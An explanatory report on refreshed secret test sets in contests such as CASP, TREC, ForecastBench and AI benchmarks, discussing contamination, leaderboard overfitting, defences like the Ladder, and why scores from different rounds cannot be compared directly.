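# Refreshed Secret Test Sets and the Comparability of Scores from Year to Year

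## What a refreshed secret test is and what people want from it

In a refreshed secret test, the organisers bring in new questions each time and withhold the answers until competitors have submitted their entries. Researchers have tested search engines and protein-structure programs this way since the early 1990s, and later applied the method to machine translation, forecasting and general AI models. Organisers do this to make it hard for competitors to prepare for the particular questions. But scores from different years are then based on different questions, so a higher score does not by itself mean a better system.

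### One round of a protein contest

Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how accurately computers can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into this shape, which laboratories can measure with X-rays or electron microscopes.

The seventeenth round took place in 2026. According to the timetable in CASP (2026), sequences came out from the last week of April to the end of July, independent assessors compared the submitted models with experiment in the autumn, and the results were due the day before a conference that opened on 30 November. During the season, CASP counted 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic servers that return a model without human help.

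One of the targets, H1319, was a spike from the shell of a human astrovirus with an antibody attached to it. CASP posted the sequences on 5 May. Servers had three days to submit models, and human teams had two weeks, until 19 May. That day CASP posted the complex again, this time with the number of copies of each chain, and accepted new models until 2 June. Under CASP's *Questions and Answers*, a team can normally submit up to five models of a target.

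The answer already existed when CASP posted the sequences. The laboratory had deposited its electron-microscope map in a public archive, the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), about a year earlier, on 28 April 2025. The archive kept the map closed until 8 July 2026, according to EMDB's *Structure of the human astrovirus VA1 capsid spike bound to antibody 7C8* (2026), and by then nobody could change a model.

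The scheme depends on laboratories keeping their structures secret. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* forbid preprints, abstracts and even pictures on web pages until predictions for the target close. Structures sometimes become public anyway. The organisers cancelled one target, an antibody bound to an influenza protein, a week after posting it because of a preprint, and another after one day because a different research group's structure had come out.

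This report uses four terms for both CASP and very different contests. An *item* is one unit of a test, such as a protein or complex in CASP, or a question, a search topic or an event to forecast in other contests. A *round* is one cycle of a contest, with its own set of items. An *entrant* is any system, team or person that receives a score in a round. To *refresh* a test is to replace some or all of its items between rounds.

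### Secret, new and used once

A CASP target has three properties that people often treat as one. Its answer is secret while entries are open, the target is new, and CASP uses it in only one round. Each property can occur without the other two.

A *secret test set* is a set of items that entrants cannot see, or whose answers they cannot see, before they submit their entries. CASP shows everyone the question and hides only the answer, which works because nobody can look at a sequence and write down the measured structure. When any patient person can solve a puzzle, hiding the answer achieves little, so the organisers have to hide the question too.

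Keeping a test set secret does not stop teams from learning about it if the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids that tests abstract reasoning in AI systems, had a fixed hidden test set. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on the competition built around these puzzles, records that four competitions since 2019 had used the same 100 private tasks, and that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. A team could learn a little about the hidden tasks by changing its program and seeing how the score changed. The paper that introduced the successor test, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), warns that over thousands of submissions, programs may come to fit the quirks of those 100 tasks. This is called *overfitting to a test*, where gains on particular items do not carry over to new items of the same kind.

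A test that its makers publish immediately is new but not secret. The public part of ARC-AGI-2, which came out in early 2025, is close to this. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists 120 public evaluation tasks and two non-public sets of the same size. Anyone could read the public tasks, including people gathering material to train a model. *Contamination* occurs when test items or their answers get into a system's training material. Its effect can be large. In one experiment in *CleanScore* (2026), deliberately leaked questions raised a model's accuracy on them by 49 points, although another leak in the same paper lowered it by 18.

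Some secret test sets are also more secret than others. ARC-AGI-2 has two non-public sets, only one of which has passed through AI companies' commercial interfaces. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this set therefore carries some risk of leakage.

Suppose an examination board seals a paper after one sitting and gives it to a different group of pupils a year later. The paper is secret and new to every pupil who sits it, but the board has used it twice. This reuse is milder than in ARC-AGI-1, where teams could submit repeatedly. Each pupil gets one attempt, so the main risk is that last year's pupils remember questions and pass them on. Test items can also be used only once without being secret or new, as when a teacher takes each week's quiz from a published book of exercises and never repeats a page.

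### Ranking entrants and measuring progress

People use the scores from such contests to rank entrants within a round and to measure change between rounds. For example, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had ranked first in several categories of the 2026 round of CASP. To measure change, the organisers compared rounds in their call for targets for 2026, writing that the 2024 results suggest a plateau in some key areas.

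Replacing every item suits the first use very well. All entrants get the same proteins on the same timetable, so an unusually hard set is hard for the whole field, and nobody has practised on it. Rankings still need some caution, because groups choose which items to attempt. In CASP's count from the 2026 season, 108 groups had sent models of complexes that join different proteins, but only 58 had sent models of complexes that join protein with RNA or DNA. A ranking is fair among groups that tried the same items, and nobody needs to know how hard those items were compared with the items of two years before.

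If the average score rises between rounds, the methods may have improved, the items may have been easier, or both. A *difficulty shift* is a change between rounds in how hard the items are for an entrant of unchanged ability. The average scores alone are not enough to distinguish a difficulty shift from progress.

The organisers of these contests know this. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, tests how well search systems find relevant documents. In *TREC* (2007), Voorhees, then the manager of NIST's retrieval group, warned readers not to look for improvement in the scores from year to year, since any difference probably comes from the change of test collection. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues similarly say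 that some of CASP's apparent gain on protein complexes between 2022 and 2024 may reflect a slightly easier set of targets.

In CASP the shift is partly deliberate. The call for targets suggests that laboratories judge a structure's difficulty by trying AlphaFold3, a leading structure-prediction program from Google DeepMind. If AlphaFold3 already produces a good model, the structure is probably too easy for the contest; "If it struggles, we want it." This suits the contest's declared aim of bringing about breakthroughs where current methods fail, but it makes progress harder to track over time. If the programs improve and the targets get harder at the same pace, the average score stays the same.

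Where possible, CASP's assessors also apply the previous round's criteria, so that readers can tell how a change of criteria affected the results. Even then, the proteins differ from one round to the next.

Scores on a fixed test are easy to compare from year to year, but a rise may partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. ARC-AGI-1, for example, used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024. Replacing all the tasks removes that worry but leaves no common measure for comparing scores from different years.

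*Linking* is any method of putting scores from different tests on one scale. *Equating* is the strict form of linking, for tests designed to be interchangeable. Linking needs a basis for comparing rounds, such as a few repeated items, a few unchanged systems run on both sets, or an outside estimate of each item's difficulty. Contests differ a good deal in which of these they can provide.

### How the contests differ

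Part of the difference is who supplies the items. CASP relies on proteins that laboratories are already working on and are willing to keep confidential, because it cannot order proteins to a specification. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 laboratory groups from 15 countries suggested 103 structures for the 2024 round. By contrast, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully automated system for testing how well AI models predict future events. Every two weeks the system draws 1,000 questions from a bank that it updates nightly, and the models have 24 hours to answer.

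| Contest | Who supplies the items | When the answers come to exist | How often the items change | Do organisers publish old items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP (protein structure) | Laboratories that are solving structures | Before or during the round, inside the laboratory | Every two years | Usually, though a laboratory can ask for continued confidentiality |
| Translation contests | Organisers, who collect texts | Before the round, as human translations; judges may also rate the entries afterwards | Usually every year | Mostly; some hold texts back to use again |
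| TREC (document search) | Organisers of each task | After the entries are in, when assessors judge the documents | Every year | Yes, within licensing limits |
| ForecastBench | Four forecasting platforms and five datasets | When the event happens or the data appear | A new sample every two weeks | Yes |
| Forecasting tournaments for people | Organisers, who write questions | When the event happens or the deadline passes | Throughout a season | Entrants see the questions from the start |
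| Chatbot contests | Judges, in live conversation | When a judge gives a verdict | With each conversation | Some publish transcripts |
| School examinations | Examination boards | Before the sitting | Usually every sitting | Many do; boards that reuse items keep those secret |

How an answer can leak depends largely on when it comes to exist. For many CASP targets, somebody already has the answer while the entrants are working, and a careless preprint is enough to spoil the target. In TREC, human assessors make the relevance judgments only after the entrants have submitted their results, so no entrant can obtain them in advance. Entrants receive a set of documents, often close to a million, and a list of topics, each a statement of what a user wants to find. The assessors then read the documents that the entrants ranked highest, typically the top 100 from each, and decide which are relevant.

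Forecasting tests go further, because not even the assessor can know the answers in advance, but final scores have to wait for the outcomes. Some ForecastBench questions require predictions at horizons from seven days to ten years, so part of a question set has no final score until long after the models that answered it are obsolete. For questions from prediction platforms, Karger and colleagues score each forecast against the current crowd forecast until the outcome is known.

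What happens to old items matters just as much for comparison. TREC publishes its collections so that researchers can try out new search methods on them at any time, and Voorhees counts this reuse among their main benefits. Structures from CASP generally end up in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive used to train structure-prediction programs, so the test items of one round can become training material for the next. Both practices help the field, but a published item cannot be secret again, so a contest that publishes everything needs a way to compare rounds that does not rely on repeating secret questions.

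## How new items resist gaming, and what they leave open

Entrants can raise their scores in several ways without building a better system, and new items stop only some of these methods. In each case it matters whether the items are secret, whether they are new, and whether the organisers use them only once.

### Routes to an inflated score

The most familiar form of gaming is memorization. If a question and its answer are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on text from much of the public internet. A new item prevents this if it is newer than the training data and no near copy already existed. Keeping an item secret also prevents it, for as long as the item stays secret. Using an item only once does not prevent memorization by itself.

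Teams can also tune a system using the scores from repeated submissions, which was the worry about ARC-AGI-1. This works even if they never see an item, so a new secret test can become much less useful within months. Replacing the items after each round limits the problem to that round, and giving each entrant only one score removes it.

A team can do well by luck alone if it tries many versions of a system and reports the best. New items remove this advantage when the team has to choose its version before the round. But a team that can enter a hundred versions in the round and publish only the top result can get lucky again on the new items, so organisers also have to limit entries. CASP, for example, allows at most five models per target. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, companies have tested several private versions of a model before publishing one.

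New items don't stop entrants from learning the format and the usual topics. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that every answer is a positive whole number, apart from a few probable errors. A model trained on many such problems can exploit this pattern on similar new ones. Some test makers generate items from templates and change only the numbers each time. Each item is then new and appears only once, but together the items cover a tiny part of the subject.

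Whether learning the format counts as gaming depends on what the test is for. A program trained on old CASP targets has learned something about proteins, which is what the contest is meant to encourage, but a chatbot trained on how examiners phrase questions may not have improved at anything except the test.

Items can also leak through the people and machines that handle them. CASP lost one of its 2026 targets because of a preprint. Truong, Wang and colleagues compare models with pupils in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* to explain an extra difficulty with AI tests. A pupil remembers little of an examination paper, but an organiser who tests a commercial model has to send the full text of every item to the company's servers, where the company can log it. Zhang, Da and colleagues faced this problem with their own secret test. They sent the items because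 they believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but kept back a few spare items in case they were wrong. A new item has had less time to leak, and if the organisers never use it again, a leak after the round does not harm later rounds.

In a forecasting contest, an entrant can improve its chance of coming first by gambling on one outcome, and this works just as well when every question is secret, new and used only once. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a set of questions about American politics in 2025, asked in 2023, when the 2024 presidential election looks like an even bet. An entrant can pick a winner and make every other forecast fit that guess. This gives an excellent score half the time and fails completely the other half. An entrant who gives honest probabilities is much less likely to come first.

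| Route | If items are secret | If items are new | If organisers use items in one round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Stops it while the secret holds | Stops it | No effect alone |
| Tuning on repeated feedback | No effect | No effect once scores start coming back | Confines it to the round; one score per entrant stops it |
| Best of many tries | No effect | Removes the excess if the team chooses beforehand | No effect without a limit on entries |
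| Learning format and topics | Little effect if old items are public | No effect | No effect |
| Leaks through people or servers | A leak is a failure of secrecy | Leaves less time for a leak | Makes a later leak harmless |
| Correlated bets in forecasting | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### The best of a hundred tries

Suppose a test has 500 items and a system has an even chance of getting each one right. The system's expected score is 50%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from its expected value by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points.

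Now a team makes 100 equally good versions of the system, whose scores vary independently. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. So the highest-scoring version gets about 55.6%, and the team can report a gain of 5.6 points without having made any progress. On 500 new items, the same version will score 50% on average.

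The same calculation for other cases gives these average excesses, in percentage points:

| Items in the test | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The size of the test matters more than the number of tries. This is a disadvantage for tests of very hard problems, which tend to be small because the items are expensive to write.

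Independence is a strong assumption, because versions of one system usually fail on many of the same items. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, and chance lifts the best score less far above the others. If the chance errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to 2.8 points. The versions may also differ in real ability, in which case the top scorer is probably better than the rest and only part of its lead is luck.

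This calculation matters for detecting contamination because a version that loses five points on new items looks as if it had memorised the old answers, even if no item ever leaked.

Teams can gain much more from the feedback by combining their submissions than by picking the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final list by taking the majority vote of the kept lists on each item. The kept lists are, on average, right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 500 items and 100 random lists, the final list should score about 60%, against 55.6% for the best single list. The gap widens with more lists, because the gain from voting grows roughly with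 the square root of their number, while the gain from picking the best grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Neither gain carries over to new items, on which the attacker can only guess and should score about 50%.

### Rationing the feedback from a fixed test

A fixed test keeps scores comparable, and organisers may be able to protect a hidden one by telling entrants less about their results.

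One method is the reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A holdout is a set of data that an analyst keeps aside for checking results. Here the analyst works freely on an open training set and can reach the hidden set only through a program called Thresholdout, which handles each query as follows:

1. It computes the score on the open set and on the hidden set.
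2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the score on the open set. The analyst could have calculated that score alone, and learns only that it holds up.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Only queries that reveal overfitting therefore count against the analyst's limit. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the analyst overfits fewer times than roughly the square of the number of hidden items.

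They also simulated what happens without such protection. They made a training set and a hidden set of 10,000 cases each. Every case had 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to them, so no method could truly beat 50%. A simulated analyst found attributes that appeared to correlate with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in the training set into a classifier. Its accuracy was above 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. When the analyst could use the hidden set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared, although the program's reported scores could be off by up to four points. The simulation used looser settings than the proof requires.

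The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best again. This hides small changes in score, which are mostly noise, so the team can't use them to guide its next submission. One version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores.

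For *k* submissions and *n* hidden items, Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. On an ordinary leaderboard, such as Kaggle's, an attacker can push the error up in proportion to the square root of *k*/*n*. Blum and Hardt tried the voting attack on both, with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a badly inflated score, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from luck alone. They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and it barely changed the rankings. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped.

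The guarantee weakens if a team opens several accounts and collects feedback through each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which avoids the problem.

For tests of AI models, these methods leave two large gaps. First, they need many items. With ARC-AGI-1's 100 items and 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about half the whole scale, even before any constant factor, so it guarantees nothing useful. Second, they protect only against what entrants learn from scores, so limiting score feedback does not help if the items themselves reach a training set. The Ladder also hides a result that matters for tracking progress, because a company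 whose new model is no better than its last would see the old score again.

### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Economists have a different argument for secrecy, that candidates who cannot know which part of the syllabus will come up have to study all of it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in 1830, and Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) turned it into a mathematical model in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*.

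In the model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. One task is easier for the worker, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces how much each task will pay, the worker concentrates on the easy one. The employer can instead announce two pay schedules, one favouring each task, and promise to choose between them at random after the work is done. A cautious worker then does some of both, in case the schedule favouring the harder task is chosen.

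Secrecy exposes workers to risk, and the employer has to pay cautious workers more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that some open scheme is better than any secret one when the worker has no private knowledge, when the worker is not cautious enough to work on both tasks, or when the employer does not much need balanced effort. Secrecy is clearly better in certain other cases, such as when one task is only slightly easier than the other.

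An AI company preparing for a test fits parts of this well. It knows better than the organisers which skills are easy to train for, and the organisers usually do want broad ability. The assumption that the company is cautious is weaker. The winner gets most of the attention on a leaderboard, and a company that can test many versions and publish one loses little from a bad draw. Such a company may prefer to gamble, as in the election example, and uncertainty about the test would then do little to make it prepare broadly.

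Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider applicants who can improve how they look without improving what they are, such as students who repeatedly retake an admissions test. In one example, half the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the rest are unqualified and have a value of 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and an unqualified applicant can fake a 2 at a cost of 0.5. If the judge accepts only applicants with a 2, all the unqualified applicants fake it and get in, so the judge is right half the time. If the judge also accepts applicants with a 1 with probability one half, the gain from faking only equals its cost, so nobody fakes. The judge is then right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

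*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) has since shown that the best random rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, and more accurate under some conditions. But the judge has to keep the promise to choose at random. Once everyone has applied honestly, the judge would do better to drop the lottery and accept only the 2s, and applicants who expect this will go back to faking. Braverman and Garg also assume that the judge knows how hard it is to fake.

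Truong and colleagues apply both models to AI tests and treat a hidden, changing set of items as a kind of random rule. This is only loosely comparable to the admissions lottery, which works because the judge deliberately rewards some applicants who did not fake. Drawing new items does not do this. Another of Braverman and Garg's results fits better. In their example, a judge who sees only a noisy measure of each applicant is more accurate than one who sees a perfect measure, because the noise makes faking less worthwhile. A score on a random sample of items is also a noisy measure. Neither model covers memorised answers, and Braverman and Garg doubt that secrecy is a practical defence, since some information always leaks over time.

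### Old items against new ones

Researchers have measured how much old tests inflated AI models' scores, mostly using models from 2023 and 2024 that companies have since replaced. The most careful comparison uses GSM1k, a test that Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built to match GSM8k. People wrote 2,108 new problems without using AI, aiming to match the old ones in number of steps. Reviewers discarded problems with errors or disputed answers, and the team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched too, leaving 1,205.

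Several checks suggested that the new test set was about as hard as the original, GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

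Other models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. That figure probably overstates the worst model's real gap, because it is the largest of many noisy differences. The Phi and Mistral families provide better evidence of a real gap, since nearly every model in them did worse. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k also tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation, though the relationship explained only about a third of the variation. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Even Phi-2, which fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

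GSM1k could not show how much a model gained from knowing the format, because the new problems closely resembled the old ones and that advantage would raise scores on both sets equally.

Old and new items can also be compared by date. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming test that takes its problems from online coding contests and records when each appeared. By May 2024 it held 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. The researchers test each model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. When they also looked at earlier problems, they found that DeepSeek's model did much worse on problems published after August 2023 than on older ones, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o on those after October 2023 and Mistral's Codestral on those after January 2024.

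A drop like this could also mean that the contests had become harder. That is less likely because the three models' scores dropped at different dates, and harder problems should have hurt them all at the same time. Stated cutoff dates are not exact. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed the visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only items from after the model's release.

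*Test of Time*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Dev and colleagues at the computational linguistics conference ACL, made it less clear what a drop in scores means, and especially what the absence of one means. The team collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had an AI model, o4-mini, turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models from four companies, with different cutoffs, tried the problems. If the models had memorised the older papers, they should have done worse on problems from papers after their cutoffs, but on average they did 2.2 points better.

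The researchers then made simpler questions by blanking out words in the papers' abstracts. This time, the scores of three models fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. On abstracts from an earlier dataset, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The type of question changed the pattern, even when the questions came from the same set of papers.

They repeated the experiment on LiveCodeBench, using o4-mini to rewrite 400 problems without changing the correct solutions. After the rewrite, the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. Rewriting had a weaker effect on questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

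To see why, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper was among the top three for every fill-in-the-blank question, but for only a quarter of the AI-written problems. The study is small, but its results fit the idea that a rewritten question no longer triggers the model's memory of its source.

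A drop in scores at the cutoff is some evidence of memorised items, but steady scores are poor evidence of a clean test, and the researchers explicitly do not treat them as such. Rewriting an old item seems to remove some of the advantage of having seen it, which suggests an easy partial defence. The findings do not explain why scores on the AI-written problems rose after the cutoff. The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the newer problems easier.

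There is also evidence that heavily reused tests can still rank systems well. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard of the photo-quality contest, which had 1,785 submissions. Their explanation is that teams that only check whether a new version clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own.

The best-known study of this kind, and the model for GSM1k, is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues. They made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had reused for most of a decade, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better models led by even more on the new images than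 on the old ones. Overfitting to the old images should have shrunk those leads, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Rankings do not always stay this stable on new items. Jain and colleagues compared LiveCodeBench with HumanEval, an older public programming test, and found a group of models that did well on HumanEval but poorly on the new problems. Most were openly available models that developers had trained further for particular uses. The image classifiers were trained on a separate set of pictures, so their developers could overfit to the test mainly by scoring models on it repeatedly. A language model's training data can include the test itself, along with other text from the web. Some models are trained on more of the test than others, which can change the order of the scores as well as their level.

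## Why scores from different rounds cannot be compared directly

When the best score changes from one round to the next, several things may have changed at once. The change in score is a sum of four terms:

change in score = A + D + R + E

- A is the change in ability, meaning how many more points this year's system would get than last year's if both took the same test.
- D is the difficulty shift, in points. If the organisers now choose from a harder stock of items, an unchanged system would score lower, and D is negative.
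- R is the effect of new rules or new scoring on answers that have not changed.
- E is sampling error, the luck of which items from the stock end up in each round and how the systems happen to do on them.

R is easy to overlook. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, raised the time limit for grading answers on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds. Some slow but correct programs that had failed under the old limit now passed, although neither the questions nor the models had changed.

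Two average scores give only one number, the difference between them, and one number cannot determine four unknowns. A rise of 2 points, for example, could come about in any of these ways:

| Explanation | Ability | Difficulty | Scoring | Luck | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, partly hidden by harder items | +7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| No progress, easier items | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
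| No progress, more lenient marking | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| A weaker system and a lucky set of items | −3 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +2 |

### A gain of two points

Suppose last year's best system scored 60% on 100 items, and this year's best scored 62% on 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 7 percentage points. Even if both sets came from the same pool of items, a rough 95% range for the true gain would run from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 15.

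Now suppose the new items are 5 points harder. Last year's system would have scored about 55% on them, so the best estimate of the gain is 7 points rather than 2. That is still only about one standard error from zero, which is too little to be confident that there was any gain.

Using more items reduces the effect of luck but not the difficulty shift. Each round would need about 4,800 items for a difference of 2 points to be twice its standard error. With 10,000 items per round, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, but an analyst who ignored the shift would report a gain of about 2 points with great confidence when the true gain was 7.

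Few contests have nearly that many items. In *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011) looked back at TREC's search contests and concluded that 50 queries can reliably show only fairly large effects, and that even 100 are almost certainly too few to detect a small but consistent improvement.

### What cancels when systems take the same items

If two systems take the same items under the same rules, D and R affect both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they share, so replacing every item does not harm the ranking within a round.

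Giving both systems the same items also cancels some of the luck. Suppose both systems from the example take this year's 100 items, and the new one scores 62 and the old one 60. They are both right or both wrong on 84 of the items, which have no effect on the gap. Of the other 16, the new system gets nine right and the old one seven. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points instead of 7.

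Comparing entrants on the same test set cancels only the difficulty they share. Some items are harder for one entrant than for another, and the way organisers choose items can make this worse. For example, CASP prefers structures that AlphaFold3 gets wrong, which puts AlphaFold3 at a disadvantage against a program that is no better overall but fails on different proteins.

Several fields have ways to link scores from different rounds. Protein assessors rate the difficulty of each target, examination boards repeat secret questions, and retrieval researchers run old systems on new topics. Forecasting researchers adjust for the difficulty of each question, and statisticians estimate ability and difficulty together.

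### Four claims about progress

People who say that systems are getting stronger can mean quite different things, and some of these claims need much more evidence than others.

The easiest claim to support is that one system beat another. If both answered the same items under the same rules, the lead only has to be larger than luck would explain.

Organisers can establish that this year's best system is better than last year's without knowing how much better it is. It is enough to show that the new items are no easier, the marking is no more lenient, and the rise in score is well beyond the sampling error. A flat score under the same conditions doesn't show whether ability improved, because harder items could be hiding a gain. If last year's system still runs, the simplest solution is to test it on the new items too.

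To measure how much better one system is than another from a different round, we need to know how much the test's difficulty changed, and any error in that estimate carries over in full to the answer. A method that ranks systems reliably can still measure the distances between them poorly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the quality of AI models, then estimated how fast the price of AI services was falling after adjusting for that quality. The result was 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (the agreement was 0.998, where 1 would be perfect), but it changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate.

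The hardest claim to support is that progress is speeding up. Testing it means comparing two gains, which requires at least three rounds and involves two shifts in difficulty. An error in the estimated difficulty of the middle round counts twice, because it makes one gain look bigger and the other smaller. With 100 new items per round and scores near 60%, sampling error alone gives the difference between the two gains a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

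Even with perfect measurement, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale. Suppose the best scores on one unchanged test are 80%, 90% and 95% in three successive years. In percentage points, progress is slowing, because the gain falls from 10 to 5. In error rate, it is steady, because the rate halves each year. In the ratio of right to wrong answers, it is accelerating, because the ratio rises from 4 to 9 to 19.

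All three descriptions are correct, so anyone who says that progress is accelerating needs a reason to prefer one scale over the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and tests on a common scale, partly to detect such accelerations. It assumes that a model's accuracy usually rises roughly linearly with its capability.

### Luck and deliberate hardening

Chance in the selection of test items raises scores in some rounds and lowers them in others. This effect shrinks as the sets get larger and tends to average out over many rounds. The effect of organisers deliberately making items harder does not average out, because they do so when entrants have improved.

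If entrants would gain 6 points a year on any fixed test set, but the organisers make each year's new set 6 points harder, a best score of about 60% will stay at about 60%. After five years, the scores look flat even though entrants would have gained 30 points on a fixed set. Averaging more rounds only makes the apparent lack of progress more convincing.

A recent change to CritPt, a test of research-level physics, makes it possible to estimate the effect of hardening. For the October 2026 version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the 30 of the test's 70 questions that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can solve all 30 removed questions, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on the full set.

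The removal would then have lowered the leader's score by 12 points but widened its lead from 6 points to 11. Questions that every model solves add the same amount to every score, so dropping them widens the gaps between models. This makes the test better for comparing current models, but someone who compares the new scores with old ones will see a drop even though the models have not become worse.

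Making tests harder does less damage to comparisons if the organisers keep each test's results separate. Zobel and colleagues point to speech recognition, where researchers began the 1990s with carefully recorded readings. They moved on to broadcasts and then to conversation once the error rates on the readings had fallen to a few percent. A well-known chart shows error rates falling on one set of recordings after another. A single line showing the error rate on the newest set would have jumped at every switch, as if the systems had become worse.

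### An index that fell while the models improved

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests of AI models. The company occasionally changes the mix, so each version of the index is in effect a new round. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new high of 68, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), though some later accounts give 69. Almost a year later, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 61.

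| Date | Version of the index | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | 68 | GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | 3.0 | 73 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 | GPT-5.2 |
| 9 June 2026 | 4.0 | 65 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 24 July 2026 | 4.1 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 6 August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.1.1 | 66 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
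| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

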